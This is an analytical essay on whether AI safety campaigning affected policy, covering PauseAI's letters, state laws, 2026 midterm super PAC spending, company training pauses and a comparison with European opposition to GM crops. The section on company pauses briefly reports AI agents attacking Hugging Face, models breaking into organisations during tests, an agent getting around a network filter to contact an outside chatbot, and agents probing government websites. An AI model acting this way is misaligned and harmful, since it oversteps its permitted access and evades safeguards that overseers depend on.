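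Tea Party rallies were larger in places where the weather was dry. Those places later had stronger local Tea Party groups and gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who weren't there.

One weakness of the method is that neighbouring towns tend to have the same weather, so hundreds of rallies provide far fewer independent observations. The Tea Party was also already close to one of the two main parties, which could turn its supporters' energy into votes. Nobody knows whether a movement without such ties would get the same results.

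Researchers can't yet use this comparison of rainy and dry places to measure the effect of AI campaigns. They would need hundreds of rallies on the same day, large enough for bad weather to make a noticeable difference, and an outcome that varies from place to place, as votes for Congress do. A company's decision to stop training a model happens only once, so it can't be compared between rainy and dry places.

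Campaigners could run smaller experiments themselves. In one that Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole reported in 2015, constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. In 2025, PauseAI UK's volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign a letter to Google DeepMind, and 14 MPs signed. PauseAI UK could have tested whether the emails worked by asking volunteers to write only in a randomly chosen half of the constituencies. If 12 of the 14 MPs had come from that half, chance would have been an unlikely explanation, but a split of eight to six would not have shown an effect.

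Without such evidence, one can still ask whether the campaign came before the decision, whether any steps linking the two can be traced, and whether something else explains the decision equally well.

### The pause letter and the letter to Google DeepMind

The pause letter of March 2023 didn't produce a pause, but governments became much more active in the following months. In July seven American AI companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House, in October President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and in November Britain held the first AI safety summit and set up an institute to test models.

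All of this came after the letter, which could plausibly have contributed, since several signatories had hoped to alert governments. But ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of everyday conversation, so officials would probably have acted in 2023 without the letter, though perhaps with less attention to extreme risks. The letter can't have started the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed two years earlier.

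PauseAI UK claims a more specific success with its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which it published on 29 August 2025 with the names of 60 politicians, later 63. Most signatories sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They included two bishops and a former defence secretary.

British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the 2024 Seoul summit. The company had released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report and wouldn't say whether the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, had tested it. Time magazine, which broke the story, then established that the institute hadn't had access before release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute did test its models.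 A couple of months later, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before releasing it.

The order of events fits PauseAI UK's claim. The claim is also plausible because a company that has just had to admit to a magazine that it shared a model late has a good reason to share the next one on time. However, early access for the institute would not by itself meet any of the letter's three demands. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and say when they did their tests.

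*Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes two years of collaboration that already included testing frontier models, so the institute's testers might have received Gemini 3 Pro early even without the letter. The letter may well have helped, and this is still the clearest case of a company doing roughly what an AI protest group wanted soon after the group had embarrassed it. Google's internal messages from that autumn would be better evidence of the letter's effect than the dates are.

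### State laws and the attempt to ban them

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many AI safety advocates had opposed the ban, as had much more powerful people. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it, child-safety groups had campaigned against it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. PauseAI's protests that summer drew a few dozen people. The ban would very probably have failed without those protests, although safety advocates working in Washington may have helped to build the coalition against it.

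The Senate's vote didn't settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a proposed Frontier AI Act would override state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah whose own bill would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

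California and Illinois passed AI laws in 2026, and the California laws had industry backing. A law that companies support is weak evidence of a campaign's power, because the campaign didn't have to overcome its main opponent. Two earlier California bills show how much industry's position can matter. In 2024, after most of the industry had fought it, the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. A year later he signed a milder bill, endorsed by Anthropic, that mainly required companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Safety advocates campaigned for both bills, so their support can't explain why only one became law.

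Campaigners may still have influenced the milder law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and he might not have tried again if nobody had cared about the first. To find out how much campaigners contributed to the 2026 laws, researchers would have to compare the first drafts with the final texts and see whose amendments legislators accepted.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, the super PAC network Public First, which wants stricter AI rules, competed with Leading the Future, the industry network that wants light national rules. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published at least two days after the vote.

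| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | more than $63 million, by its own count | at least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

The industry network won 85% of its races and the safety network 59%, but these percentages are weak evidence of influence. A network that backed 40 certain winners and lost its other eight races would still have won 83%. Leading the Future backed many candidates who hardly needed its help. In May, for instance, it was backing Kevin Hern for a Senate seat in Oklahoma, and Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* already called him the front-runner.

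*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same habit at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of 18 competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. Most of that money came from crypto, so the count is weaker evidence about AI money.

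Both AI networks spent most heavily on primaries, where few people vote and many don't know the candidates. By late October they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, Sledge found. In the most expensive primary, Bores lost although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side against him. Leading the Future could claim his defeat as a victory, but Micah Lasher, who beat him, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

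The industry network kept spending despite a quarter without donations, and it says it will be active again in 2028. A report shortly before the election, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), had made the network look close to collapse. The report said the network had raised nothing between July and September, though it and its affiliates still had over $20 million, and put its spending to that point at $28.4 million. The post-election figure of at least $54 million is almost twice as high. A late burst of spending is unlikely to account for all of the gap, and the larger figure may include state contests or other costs.

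Groups in or close to the industry's network spent $4.8 million, its largest late outlay, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, where Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to a Democrat who promised to protect children online. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes many Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres or technology billionaires. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by technology workers, did better than the industry. It spent more than $1 million against the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint, and both lost (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

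But this was a very good election for Democrats everywhere, which could explain most of these results without AI money. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, while its Democrats did better. Leading the Future supported three Republicans who lost, Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, and a Democrat who won, Jared Moskowitz of Florida. If a candidate's party mattered more than support from either AI network, neither network deserves much credit for its candidates' wins.

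AI may have helped to cause the Democratic victory. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters could call several things a major factor, however, and the question put AI and data centres together, so the 56% could include people who were angry about their electricity bills and had never heard of superintelligence. More than 40 local ballot measures to restrict data centres also passed, which suggests that many of those voters had data centres in mind.

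The election did send some people to Congress who know and care about AI regulation. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. William Lawrence, a new member from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. His election is an unusually direct example of a local complaint leading to a vote for the campaigners' main demand.

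Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported the kind of state regulation that its donors oppose. It also backed Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a bill on AI kill switches, with $200,000. NDTV Profit reports that Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, campaigners gained more from the backlash than from their own super PACs.

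### What the new Congress can pass

Public alarm about AI surged in September 2026, and campaigners had attention and a place on the agenda, but legislators were about to go home to campaign. In the middle of that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost lost its chance to legislate before the elections. By the end of the month, only one measure looked possible, a weak one on the electricity costs of AI (News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026)).

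Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require another 11 senators and about 31 representatives. The Cato Institute opposes heavy regulation, so it welcomes this obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

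Several Republicans want AI rules. Moran helps lead a new cross-party AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas should become law. The proposals range from compulsory incident reports to Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a frontier AI bill to make it stricter, and her Republican co-author hadn't accepted the changes. A stricter bill may please campaigners but make it harder to win 60 votes in the Senate.

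Legislators moved faster on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, well above the 60-vote filibuster threshold, to take up a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The vote fits the view that people organise more easily against a harm they can see on their electricity bills.

Campaign slogans can be vague, but an enforceable law must specify exactly when officials may act. A draft law that Anthropic has shown to legislators defines a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A court could apply those thresholds, even if people dispute the numbers. A pause "until it is safe" would need an equally definite test for ending it. Irreplaceable, a new group that modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze, wants to halt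 all frontier development so that Congress has time to work out good legislation, but Congress would first have to pass a law imposing the halt.

### Company pauses and the White House accord

On 11 July 2026 a few hundred people marched in San Francisco to demand a conditional pause, and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The timing alone doesn't show that the march led to the pause, because OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on the same day as the march.

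The attack is a much more likely reason for OpenAI's pause than the march. OpenAI stopped one kind of training, in which models learn by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. The marchers had asked for a pause that depended on what rivals did, but OpenAI's didn't, and the company started its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic behaved similarly. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and a month later it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

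OpenAI's wider pause in September also followed accidents involving its own agents, and neither the company nor AP mentioned protesters in their accounts of it. OpenAI described an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. AP linked the pause to agents that probed US government websites over the summer.

Campaigners may have made the companies react more strongly. After July, OpenAI knew that journalists, legislators and thousands of frightened people would notice another accident. This is hard to test because no comparable accident happened before the public became alarmed. The companies also had their own reasons to be careful.

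Campaigners more plausibly influenced what executives said. In September, two months after employees published "Pacing the Frontier", Dario Amodei titled his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The shared phrase suggests influence, but Amodei had signed the employees' letter, so he may have agreed with them from the start. The strongest evidence that pressure affected someone at an AI company is that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew his second gift to Leading the Future after employees protested about the campaign against Bores. Their complaint concerned the support he then withdrew, and no accident at the company could explain his decision instead. However, the gift had also become a poor investment by then.

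On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, agreeing to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary and does not include enforcement. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

The accord resembles the promises to admit outside evaluators that Amodei and Sam Altman had made about two weeks earlier. It doesn't include the pause, treaty or ban on superintelligence that the marchers wanted. Still, Trump had dismissed the need for new AI rules earlier that month, and public alarm may be why he wanted to be seen doing something. In an AP-NORC poll that September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Campaigners contributed to that alarm, but the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the executives' warnings probably contributed more.

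### The case of genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won something close to a pause. In the mid-1980s most Europeans hadn't heard of the technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the big supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products. In June 1999 five countries refused to accept new approvals, and the EU authorised no new GM crops for several years. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

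The campaigners managed this without huge marches. Some of them occupied the offices of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, dressed as superheroes, and others protested naked at a world food summit. News events also helped a great deal. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. Neither event involved GM crops, but both probably made people less willing to trust experts about food and biology. This is encouraging for AI campaigners, whose marches are also small and who now have trigger events that involve the technology they oppose.

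Campaigners also had allies in power, including Green parties in several national governments. In 2023 it was hard to find a legislator anywhere who wanted an AI pause. British and American legislators have now proposed bills to ban superintelligence, but the sponsors don't run either government.

The comparison between AI and GM food fails in several ways. Shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, and a supermarket that dropped it lost very little. Many people use AI every day and like it, and a pause would deny them better models. No business stands between AI companies and the public as supermarkets stood between Monsanto and shoppers. The investors who fund frontier models are also betting on profits years away, so a short boycott would worry them less.

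The campaigns' opponents also have more money. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, and American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying in the six years from 1998. In 2025, Leading the Future raised more than $125 million for elections.

European and American institutions also treat strict local rules differently. When European countries had different GM laws, companies wanted a single set of rules, but the strict countries could block a weak set. American technology companies also want uniform rules instead of differing state AI laws, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, wants one standard for all 50 states. Congress can override the strict states, so differing state laws could lead to a weak national law as easily as a strong one.

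The choice of examples is also a problem, because people looking for encouragement tend to study campaigns that won. Protesters have tried to stop many technologies that are now widespread.

The largest difference between the campaigns against GM food and those for AI safety is geographical. Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food got what they wanted when their own supermarkets and governments acted, even though American farmers went on planting GM crops. For people who fear extinction from AI, a pause that covered only Europe would leave the danger almost unchanged, because companies train nearly all frontier models in the United States and China.
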